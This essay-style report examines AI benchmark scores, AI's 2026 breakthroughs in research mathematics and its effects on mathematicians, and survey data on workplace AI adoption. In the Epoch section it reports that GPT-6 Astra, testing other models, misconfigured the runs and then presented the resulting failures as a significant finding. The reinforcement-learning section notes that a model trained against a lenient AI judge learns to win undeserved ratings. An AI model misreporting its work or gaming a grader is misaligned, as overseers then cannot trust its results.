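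The July agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor if needed, and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The published scores include no older model in the new setup, so they don't show how much of the rise came from better models.

Whether the model or the software improved matters for the forecast, even if a client who gets acceptable work has no reason to care. Developers can't keep adding a critic and raising the budget fivefold every eight months, so the February 2027 estimate is a rough guide to how soon AI could reach 50 percent, and I would not plan around it.

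### How the choice of tasks moves the score

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, compares AI output with work by professionals in 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that tests and helps train AI models, has extended it with held-out tasks, which developers could not have used to prepare their models. The scores on the extended version are much lower:

| Model | Original GDPval | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
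| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five models on the original tasks and the highest on the extended version. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone would not obviously change the order like that. It is more likely that some developers had tuned their models to the public tasks, deliberately or not. The news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for its GPT-6 Astra model.

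Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) made the tasks in *GDPx* hard on purpose. They chose 11 fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, finance, law and biology. The best model scored 12 percent at the start of November. A model with that score may still handle most of the ordinary work in the same field, so the level of a score means little without knowing how hard the tasks are.

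The best model also depends on the field. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, with separate versions for different subjects. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked first on GDPx in late November, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) still called it bad at software engineering.

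### Unevenness inside one job

Averages for an occupation or job family do not show the differences between a single worker's tasks. Two AI organisations have published results from tests of their own staff's work.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

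*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Even so, Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented this as an important finding about those models.

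An Epoch researcher had tried to automate three staff tasks in February, and AI failed at all of them. In a newer round with six models, including the more recent Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of the AI research tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely, even between tasks that can be part of the same person's job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed 75 percent of the time at writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

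These rates depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. The rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. OpenAI's staff are also unusual users, since some use $23,000 worth of agent time in a day.

Log-odds make it possible to compare this pace with the two earlier ones:

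| Test | Period | Success rate | Gain in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written tasks of about 1.5 hours | Q2 2024 to Q3 2025 | 60% to 70% | 0.4 |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | March to October 2026 | 23% to 46% | 1.8 |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 to July 2026 | 2.5% to 15.8% | 3.0 |

The table's rows cover different periods and kinds of AI system, so they don't establish that AI is improving eight times faster at freelance design than at office writing. The first row covers an earlier period and models that answered a prompt once. The other two cover agents, which can use software, check their work and try again. Those agents also gained better tools over time and, on the RLI, bigger budgets. Still, if agents bring similar gains to ordinary office tasks, progress could be faster than the projection that Mertens and colleagues call an upper bound.

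### From test tasks to whole jobs

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the RLI, GDPval and a third test called APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for good results to indicate that AI could do a profession from end to end.

Before a test begins, someone prepares the information the AI will need. In the claims clerk example, that would be the form, the policy and a clear question. At work, the clerk may first have to find out that the policy changed in March, that a colleague has already phoned the claimant, or that the claimant is asking about the wrong policy. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult or expensive for firms to give AI the information included in the study's prompts, and that regulation may prevent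 them from doing so.

Test makers also leave out work they can't score. The RLI excludes projects that involve talking to clients, which rules out customer service and tutoring. It excludes physical work and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The MIT test excludes tasks that require opening files or going back and forth with other people. The tests therefore leave out much of an ordinary working day, and probably some of the work that is hardest for AI.

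Tasks in a job also depend on one another. Suppose a project needs an agent to monitor a training run and then write the code that serves the finished model. If the agent succeeds at these tasks 79 and 25 percent of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it would complete both only 20 percent of the time. A person can step in between the tasks, but the project then still needs that person. A bottleneck task therefore limits the speed of the whole project, and an average of 46 percent does not mean that AI can replace 46 percent of researchers. In September, an earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

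Old scores understate what AI can do now, because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The MIT data end in the third quarter of 2025. If their trend has continued, the best models would now succeed on about 79 percent of the 90-minute tasks, not 70. The RLI scores from July predate Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Even in July, the Scale Labs page with the new score of 15.8 percent still had the heading "Absolute Automation is Near Zero".

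The tests are becoming harder to keep up to date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest review (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Test makers need tasks that models still fail, and they may drop those that have become too easy. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work, so the test's 65 percent score leaves out a task that AI had already begun to take over.

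## Why mathematics was exposed before most other skilled fields

In research mathematics, AI went from assisting mathematicians to solving famous open problems within a year. In September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, asked its president to declare an AI emergency. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports their view that the leading models took only three months to go from about the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. Yet when Epoch AI tested public models from the same companies that autumn on tasks its own staff do, it would have sent back every result. The nature of mathematical work explains much of this difference.

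### What makes mathematics easy to hand to AI

Mathematical questions and proofs are both text, so a language model can do the whole task without hands, cameras or access to a firm's records. The knowledge it needs is mostly written down, because mathematicians publish their definitions, theorems and proofs. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a well-known geometry problem with a technique from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that an expert in that branch would probably have succeeded too, but had no reason to work on the problem. A model trained on the literature of both fields can make the connection even if no such expert takes up the problem.

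Attempts to solve a mathematical problem are easy to repeat, and failed ones hurt nobody, whereas a nurse who tried different doses on a patient to see which one worked could harm the patient. In July, the start-up founder Dmitry Rybin asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a hypothesis about network flows. According to The Washington Post, Rybin prodded the model after each failure until it produced a counterexample. He needed no licence, laboratory or university post.

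The biggest results are expensive. Baker estimates in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that the computing behind one of them cost millions of dollars. But a company with the money can run thousands of attempts at once, which is impossible with court cases or clinical trials.

Mathematical results are also unusually easy to check. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted 24,000 plus and minus signs on X. They described a set of 668 mutually perpendicular vectors, each a list of 668 entries that are either +1 or −1. Two vectors are perpendicular if the products of their matching entries add up to zero. In two dimensions, (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) are perpendicular because 1 − 1 = 0. Mathematicians had believed that such a set existed in 668 dimensions but had never found one. Once Alpöge and Claude had found one, a computer could check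 all 222,778 pairs of vectors almost instantly.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that even for harder theorems, a computer could in principle eventually find a proof, if one exists, by listing every possible proof in a fixed formal system. For any serious theorem, the list is far too long to search. AI makes the search practical by proposing promising candidates, and a reliable check removes the bad ones.

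### How a checkable answer trains a model

Checking also helps improve the models. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a scoring program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem whose answer is 42, and 4 of them end in 42. Each correct attempt earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the size of each adjustment depends on how far an attempt's reward is from the average:

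advantage = reward − average reward

The correct attempts have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves some of the time. Mathematics has plenty at every level of difficulty, and no person has to read the attempts.

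A letter to an insurance claimant has no single correct version to grade it against. Developers can pay people to rate letters, which is slow, or use a second AI model as the judge, which is less reliable. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, for example, was far more lenient than human evaluators. A model trained against such a judge would learn to produce work that gets high ratings without deserving them.

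Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the progress in 2026 came from this kind of training. The Schneier on Security essay describes AI's mathematical abilities as unplanned by-products of more capable models. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, reports that several AI companies have made mathematics their top priority, partly because its objective answers would help to convince investors. Both accounts could be partly right, but if Howlett's is, mathematics was exposed early because companies chose it as well as because it suits AI.

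### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians doing research need to know that every step of a proof is sound, because a model may reach a correct answer by a faulty argument. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check this. A small program at Lean's core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, definitions, stated assumptions and previously checked theorems.

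A textbook might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2m and 2n and noting that their sum is 2(m + n). In Lean, the author also has to state that m and n are whole numbers, give m + n as the number whose double is the sum, and justify the step from 2m + 2n to 2(m + n). If the author gives m − n instead of m + n, Lean reports an error at that point. An AI system can use the error message to repair the proof, and developers can give the system a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the final proof and 0 if it doesn't.

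Lean proofs are long and pedantic, so few mathematicians wrote them when they had to do it by hand. AI can now do much of that writing, and checking the result doesn't require understanding it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs from a large OpenAI release and checking their internal consistency without understanding any of them.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone defined "even" wrongly, Lean would accept a proof of the wrong claim. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. Lean also does not assess whether a theorem is interesting or whether anyone can follow the argument.

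### Mathematics compared with four other fields

The ratings in this table are the author's judgement of each field's main work. They are not measurements.

| Property | Mathematics | Programming | Law | Laboratory science | Nursing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs are text | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Rarely |
| Correctness is cheap to check | Yes, for proofs | Often, with tests | Rarely | Seldom, experiments are slow | Rarely |
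| Attempts are cheap to repeat | Yes | Yes | Drafts only | Simulations only | No |
| Knowledge is codified | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Errors are harmless while testing | Yes | Usually, before release | Only before a client relies on the work | Sometimes | No |
| Work needs no physical presence | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Work needs no licence | Yes | Usually | No | Usually | No |

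Programming comes closest to mathematics, but its checks are weaker. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, while a proof covers every case. A program can also pass its tests and still be slow, insecure or different from what the customer wanted.

Law, like mathematics, is done largely in text, and much of its knowledge is written down. But a court may not test a contract clause for years, and two good lawyers can disagree about it. This may help explain why language models did worse on legal tasks than one would expect from the field's exposure score. Laboratory science can check its claims reliably by experiment, but each experiment takes time, materials and often a person at the bench. Nursing has few of these properties outside its paperwork.

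The table covers only part of each job. Mathematicians also teach, which usually requires physical presence, and nurses also write notes that a language model could draft.

### From one conjecture in May to the Riemann hypothesis in November

At the start of 2026, expecting mathematics to hold out was reasonable. In February, Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who considered the field "quite 'safe'" and had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The blog post itself compared AI to an early graduate student. The main results since then are:

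| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture |
| July | Claude Fable finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions |
| August | OpenAI announces ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases more than 700 solutions to open problems |
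| 20 November | Alpöge announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude |

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of dots are placed on a plane. For about 80 years, most mathematicians had expected a known arrangement to be essentially the best possible. The Jacobian conjecture concerns when certain polynomial formulas can be run backwards, and the counterexample fit in a single social media post.

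The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question about them was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI used thousands of agents on the problem for 88 hours. WebWire's *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a collaborator at Anthropic had been close to their own solution, which led to a dispute over credit. The article says the October release contained 722 manuscripts.

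The Riemann hypothesis concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spread. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's user community certified it within a day, according to McBurnett, although nobody has read all of it. Without Lean, nobody could have checked a proof that long so quickly.

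These results make it possible to test the doubts in the August Schneier on Security essay. The essay sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. It found no case of AI building a substantial new theory, and judged the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

The Navier–Stokes solution fits the essay's account fairly well, because Baker credits several human mathematicians with key ideas behind it. The Riemann proof is harder to fit, because it is not a counterexample and the problem was not overlooked. Generations of mathematicians had tried to find a proof. It may still turn out to rearrange known ideas. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said after its release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

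The essay's judgement of AI's ability to prove theorems was out of date after about three months. The essay doubted that AI could build theories, and that question remains open, though it predicted that AI would acquire the ability "sooner rather than later".

### What has happened to mathematicians so far

Mathematicians have the highest exposure score in the 2023 ratings, and AI can now do some of their most prestigious work. If exposure led quickly to job losses, mathematics would be a good place to look for them. But the available evidence is about expectations, and most of it comes from one survey.

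Between 17 September and 8 October, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. About 85 percent of the respondents were graduate students. Asked how the probability of their staying in academic mathematics had changed over the previous couple of months, 69.9 percent said it had fallen.

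The other figures below come from the survey's charts, as reported in Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

| Question | More negative answer | More positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
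| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

Radar Digital also reports that 81 percent had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 percent had decided to do so. The 69.9 percent figure counts everyone who revised their chances downward, so a drop from 90 percent to 85 counts the same as a drop from 90 to 10. Lower expectations of getting a tenure-track job are also not the same as job losses, since many doctoral students leave academia anyway.

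Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal "temperature check" and warn that their own views may have affected the questions and which groups they contacted. They spread it through email lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Almost all the answers came in before the October release, and all came in before the Riemann proof, so opinions may have worsened or settled since then.

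The written answers suggest how AI could affect careers before any department cuts a post. One respondent had lost the incentive to work on at least two projects, fearing that AI would solve the problem after they had spent months on it. Others had stopped sharing unfinished work, and one thought partial results had become impossible to publish because someone might soon post a full solution. Young mathematicians need publications to get hired, so these changes could hurt them even if the number of jobs stays the same. Other respondents reported faster progress, and a few considered AI useless for original research.

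Most AI use in the survey was complementary. Of the respondents who listed their uses, 85 percent used AI to search the literature and 54 percent to prove specific results, but only 13 percent had used it to generate complete proofs.

A search found no counts of mathematics posts or hires since May 2026. Universities are still advertising jobs. The National Association of Mathematicians' *Job announcements* (2026) include an assistant professorship at Boston University, posted on 30 October with a start date of July 2027, and a tenure-track post in statistics at the University of the Pacific. A few advertisements can't show whether the total is rising or falling. Universities also advertise jobs long before they start, so hiring in 2026 partly reflects budgets from before the main results.

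Even if the total fell, AI would not be the only possible cause. The American Economic Association (2025) lists a higher tax on large endowments, cuts in government grants and greater difficulty obtaining student visas among the shocks to US universities in 2025. In theoretical computer science, Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2025* (2025) predicted a rocky job market because of AI, university finances and US policy. Any study of mathematics hiring would have to separate these causes, perhaps by comparing mathematics with departments that face the same budget cuts but are less exposed to AI.

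### Would a profession remain if AI proved the theorems?

At a meeting in OpenAI's offices in August, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, described a worst case in which AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts, and their expertise disappears. Litt considers this unlikely but told The Washington Post that mathematicians need to act.

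Part of this has happened before, on a small scale and without AI. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts how William Thurston, early in his career, quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but was much less successful at explaining the ideas behind the proofs. Other mathematicians left the area, and research on it dwindled. AI could do the same to many areas at once, and it may also take away the manageable problems that graduate students use to learn research.

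Two winners of the 2026 Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, disagree about whether people will keep a role in research. Yu Deng expects AI to handle technical details while people supply new theories and frameworks. He expects mathematicians to redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI improves, as they did when computers took over long calculations. Jacob Tsimerman, who has joined OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to overtake professional mathematicians at what they do now. He points out that sceptics first said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would manage contests but never research.

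Events since July support Tsimerman's view on proving theorems, but they don't yet settle whether AI will also choose the questions and build the theories. Deng's answer holds only if people always remain better than AI at some valuable work, and computers' past success at arithmetic doesn't guarantee that.

Other mathematicians don't think proving theorems is the main purpose of mathematics. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* argues that the purpose is to discover significant truths and understand how they connect. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) take a similar view in *Mathematics of the Future*, and so expect the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records. Mathematicians would instead interpret AI's results, repair and formalise the existing literature, and decide which questions matter. Departments would judge candidates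 more by talks, discussions and oral examinations, because a paper no longer proves that its author can do mathematics.

In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) predicts more work for people. Suppose an AI system designs a fusion power plant that runs on unfamiliar principles and proves it safe. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the plant, so before anyone builds the plant, someone has to understand whether the model matches reality. Sahai proposes paying whole research groups to spend a term or a year understanding a set of AI-generated ideas. AI could help each person do this faster, but Sahai thinks the pace of human understanding limits how much one person can take on.

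These are reasons people might want more human understanding, but they aren't evidence that anyone will pay for it. One survey respondent suspected that talk of explaining AI's proofs came mostly from people who already had tenure, and doubted that anyone would fund such work on a large scale.

In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) rejects this kind of adaptation and expects the profession "as we know it" to end once the strongest models are widely available. Weinreich urges mathematicians to refuse AI and build a "natural mathematics" without it. Refusing alone would be difficult. Some survey respondents would rather not use AI but feel forced to keep up with colleagues who do. For a refusal to work, departments would have to change what they reward, which would take the same hiring reform that Etingof and Gerovitch want for other reasons.

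### Why exposed research need not mean lost posts

Baker notes that most universities employ so many mathematicians mainly because so many undergraduates take mathematics classes. The number of posts therefore does not depend directly on how much research AI can do.

If a mathematics department has 30 permanent staff who each teach four courses a year, it offers 120 courses. If AI did all their research, the university would still need all 30 to teach those courses at the present load. But if it decided that staff with less research to do should teach six courses each, it would need only 20. The job losses would then depend on the university's decision about teaching loads, which it could make or avoid regardless of what AI can prove.

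Teaching could change too, though Etingof and Gerovitch think it will last, because students still attend universities in person despite having long had excellent online lectures. They also note that some posts are funded by endowments that donors gave specifically for mathematics. But demand for teaching depends on students choosing the subject. The Computational Complexity blog described a sequence in which computer science graduates struggle to find work, fewer students choose the degree, and universities then need fewer teachers. Mathematics could follow if students lose faith in the degree. Enrolments may therefore be a better early sign of lost posts than new AI-generated proofs.

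Explaining results is a bottleneck task for now. The mathematician Terence Tao divides the work that follows the first solution of a problem into generating the proof, verifying it, explaining it, publishing it and giving it a settled place in the subject. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarizes this scheme and reports that Tao considers AI strong at generating proofs and quickly improving at verifying them, but thinks the remaining stages still need people.

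Experience this year supports that division. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped write a human version of the unit distance proof, found that the top models explain easy steps at too much length and hard ones too briefly. OpenAI's August results included a new kind of infinite group. The argument connected earlier papers by two mathematicians, who quickly simplified it and built on it.

There could be a great deal of this work. If each of the 722 manuscripts from October took one research group a term, they would take 361 group-years in total, at two terms a year. But most of them probably don't deserve that much attention, and AI may learn to explain its proofs better. People could usefully do this work, whether or not a university has budgeted for it.

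Dependence on public funding could protect mathematicians' jobs or put them at risk. Governments have long supported pure mathematics for the knowledge it brings as well as for its uses, so a cheaper way to prove theorems would not necessarily end that support. But a White House report mentioned in Understanding AI used AI in mathematics as a case study when arguing for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions. One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between paying $2,000 for a professor's AI use and $40,000 a year for a postdoc.

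The administrator in that example would save money by not hiring a postdoc, without dismissing a professor. Postdocs are especially vulnerable because universities hire them mainly for research and on short contracts, while tenured staff have teaching duties and strong job protection. If AI reduces employment in mathematics, the first signs will probably be fewer postdoc positions and fewer new permanent posts. These losses would barely change national employment figures because the field is small, with about 2,000 US doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics, according to *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary* (Saunders, 2026).

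### Which fields could follow

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who attended the August meeting, suspects that mathematicians are "the canaries in the coal mine". He thinks AI companies chose mathematics as a proxy for almost any activity that requires intelligence, and will apply the same systems elsewhere.

The evidence for such a general spread is mixed. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but not in software engineering, so skill at proofs has not fully carried over even to a related field. But AI's success rate on freelance projects rose sharply between 2025 and 2026, even though clients' satisfaction is much harder to check than a proof.

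AI is most likely to reach expert level next in fields that share the properties of mathematics. It has already done so in theoretical computer science, since problems from that field featured in the August and October releases. Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, is another candidate because a successful attack is usually easy to demonstrate, and Anthropic published two AI-derived cryptanalysis results in July. Programming is nearly as strong a candidate wherever good tests exist. Parts of theoretical physics and chip design also have precise rules, though physical theories eventually have to be tested by experiment and chips have to be manufactured.

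In most other fields, the properties apply to some tasks and not to others. A computer can check that a legal brief quotes a real judgment accurately, but not whether the argument will persuade a judge. It can check that a company's accounts add up, but not that every invoice is genuine. Biologists can have AI analyse a thousand data sets in the time one cell culture takes to grow. Within each occupation, AI will probably automate the tasks that are easy to check first, leaving people to spend more of their time on the rest. Developers can also build better tests and simulations, so tasks that are hard to check today may become easier.

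Verifiability is a better predictor of where AI will surpass the best people than of where jobs will disappear first. To automate routine letters or simple customer questions, an employer only needs AI that is cheap and good enough. AI became superhuman early in mathematics, but jobs there depend largely on students and public money. Call centre jobs depend much more directly on how many calls people have to answer, so modest AI could eliminate more jobs there than an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would in mathematics.

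## How quickly workplaces adopt AI

More than 40 percent of US workers used AI in their jobs in 2026, but they used it for only about 5 percent of all working hours. Exposure scores and tests suggest that AI could help with far more. Costs, laws and customers' preferences explain much of the difference, and better models will remove only some of these obstacles.

### Why estimates of adoption run from 25 to 78 percent

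Some researchers measure AI adoption by surveying workers. The Real-Time Population Survey asks about 5,000 US adults each quarter whether they use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The economists who run it describe the results in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Gallup polled 23,717 employees in February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

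Other data on AI adoption come from firms. The Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and the consultancy Kent Applied tracks the results on its page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The payments company Ramp counts how many of its business customers pay for AI (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026).

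| What the source counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job (Real-Time Population Survey) | May 2026 | 45% |
| Employees who use AI at work at all (Gallup) | February 2026 | 50% |
| Employees who use AI at work daily or weekly (Gallup) | February 2026 | 28% |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms that use any AI technology (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025 | 78% |
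| Ramp customers that pay for AI | September 2026 | over 50% |

The Census figure gives a three-person roofing company the same weight as a hospital chain, and large firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports adoption of 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and 21 to 24 percent among those with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees.

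The executive survey also defines AI more broadly, to include robotics and machine learning for data processing. Adoption in its four countries ranged from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States, but only 41 percent of firms across the four used language models to generate text. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, notes that Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms. FRED Blog's summary that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI is therefore too strong.

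Workers report more AI use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption in late 2025 at about 18 percent of firms but 41 percent of workers. Even the 32 percent figure is below the 41 percent of workers, although not everyone at a firm that uses AI uses it personally. One likely reason is that employees use chatbots without telling the manager who fills in the Census form.

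Adoption is rising on most measures, but changes in survey wording make the trend hard to follow. The Census figure for businesses rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, while the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". It jumped when the Bureau began asking about any business function, then rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in eleven months. That is the last figure with this wording, because since 19 October an executive order has required the survey to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Among workers, adoption rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026, but Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* shows 40.5 percent for the following August. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell whether use fell or the survey reached a different mix of people.

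Usage logs from AI companies can't give an adoption rate, because they leave out people who don't use AI. They show what people use it for, though not always in what job. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind the Equitable Growth column, compares its own worker survey with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The correlation in how use was spread across tasks was no more than 0.4 between any two of the four sources. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tidy a contract may appear in the log as someone editing a document. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations fall into that category, but only 2.4 percent of workers have an occupation for which O*NET lists it.

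Worker surveys can't count tasks that no worker does any more. Customer service representatives rank second on observed exposure, which counts requests from companies' own software, but only 30 percent of them say they use AI. Both figures can be right, because if software answers half the customers, the people who answer the rest may never use it. Worker surveys therefore mainly measure AI use that complements workers, and could miss automation entirely.

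### Use by occupation and by hour

Bick and colleagues used the upper-bound version of Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores to predict what share of workers in each occupation would use AI, then compared the predictions with survey answers from August 2025 to May 2026. The scores explained about half of the variation in AI use between occupations.

| Occupation | Use AI at work | Predicted from exposure |
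|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 85.4% | 57.3% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 34.4% | 61.0% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Medical secretaries | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |

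Some of these figures may be imprecise, because the researchers included any occupation with at least 20 respondents. With a sample that small, a rate of 60 percent could easily be wrong by 20 points. The broad pattern is clearer, with people who decide how to do their own work using AI more than predicted and clerical workers using it less. Bick and colleagues suggest that set procedures, confidential records and weaker computer skills hold clerical workers back.

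A bank teller's job can be at risk even if tellers barely use AI. A chief executive can start using a chatbot at any time, but a teller has to wait for the bank to install an AI system. When it does, tellers' use of AI could go from almost none to almost total in a few months, and the new system might replace tellers instead of helping them.

Equitable Growth calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them. The task explains about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the individual worker together explain 44 percent. People who had used AI for at least six months applied it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks in the job. They may have learned with practice, or the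 keenest people may have started first.

The share of working hours spent using AI is a better indicator of automation than the number of users. In August 2026, workers spent 5.3 percent of their hours using generative AI and estimated that it saved them 2.1 percent of their hours, according to the Harvard University tracker. If users work average hours, each spends about five hours of a 40-hour week using AI and saves about two. Averaged over the whole workforce, the saving is about 50 minutes per worker a week.

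Generative AI assisted 10.1 percent of work hours in science occupations in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026). That was down from 12.7 percent a quarter earlier but up from 3.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025. These swings are probably partly noise from small samples.

Because AI is involved in so few hours, large effects on employment would be surprising so far. More than 90 percent of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected their firm's employment over the past three years. The average effect was about zero, with a fall of 0.09 percent in the United States. These averages are rough because the researchers counted every "small" effect as 2.5 percent and every "large" one as 7.5 percent. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next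 three years. Executives in Britain who expected cuts thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a similar result from the Census Bureau. In the Bureau's survey last winter, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. These small percentages deserve some caution because when the Bureau first asked, two years earlier, 5.4 percent of firms reported an effect, although only about 5 percent used AI under the narrower definition of the time.

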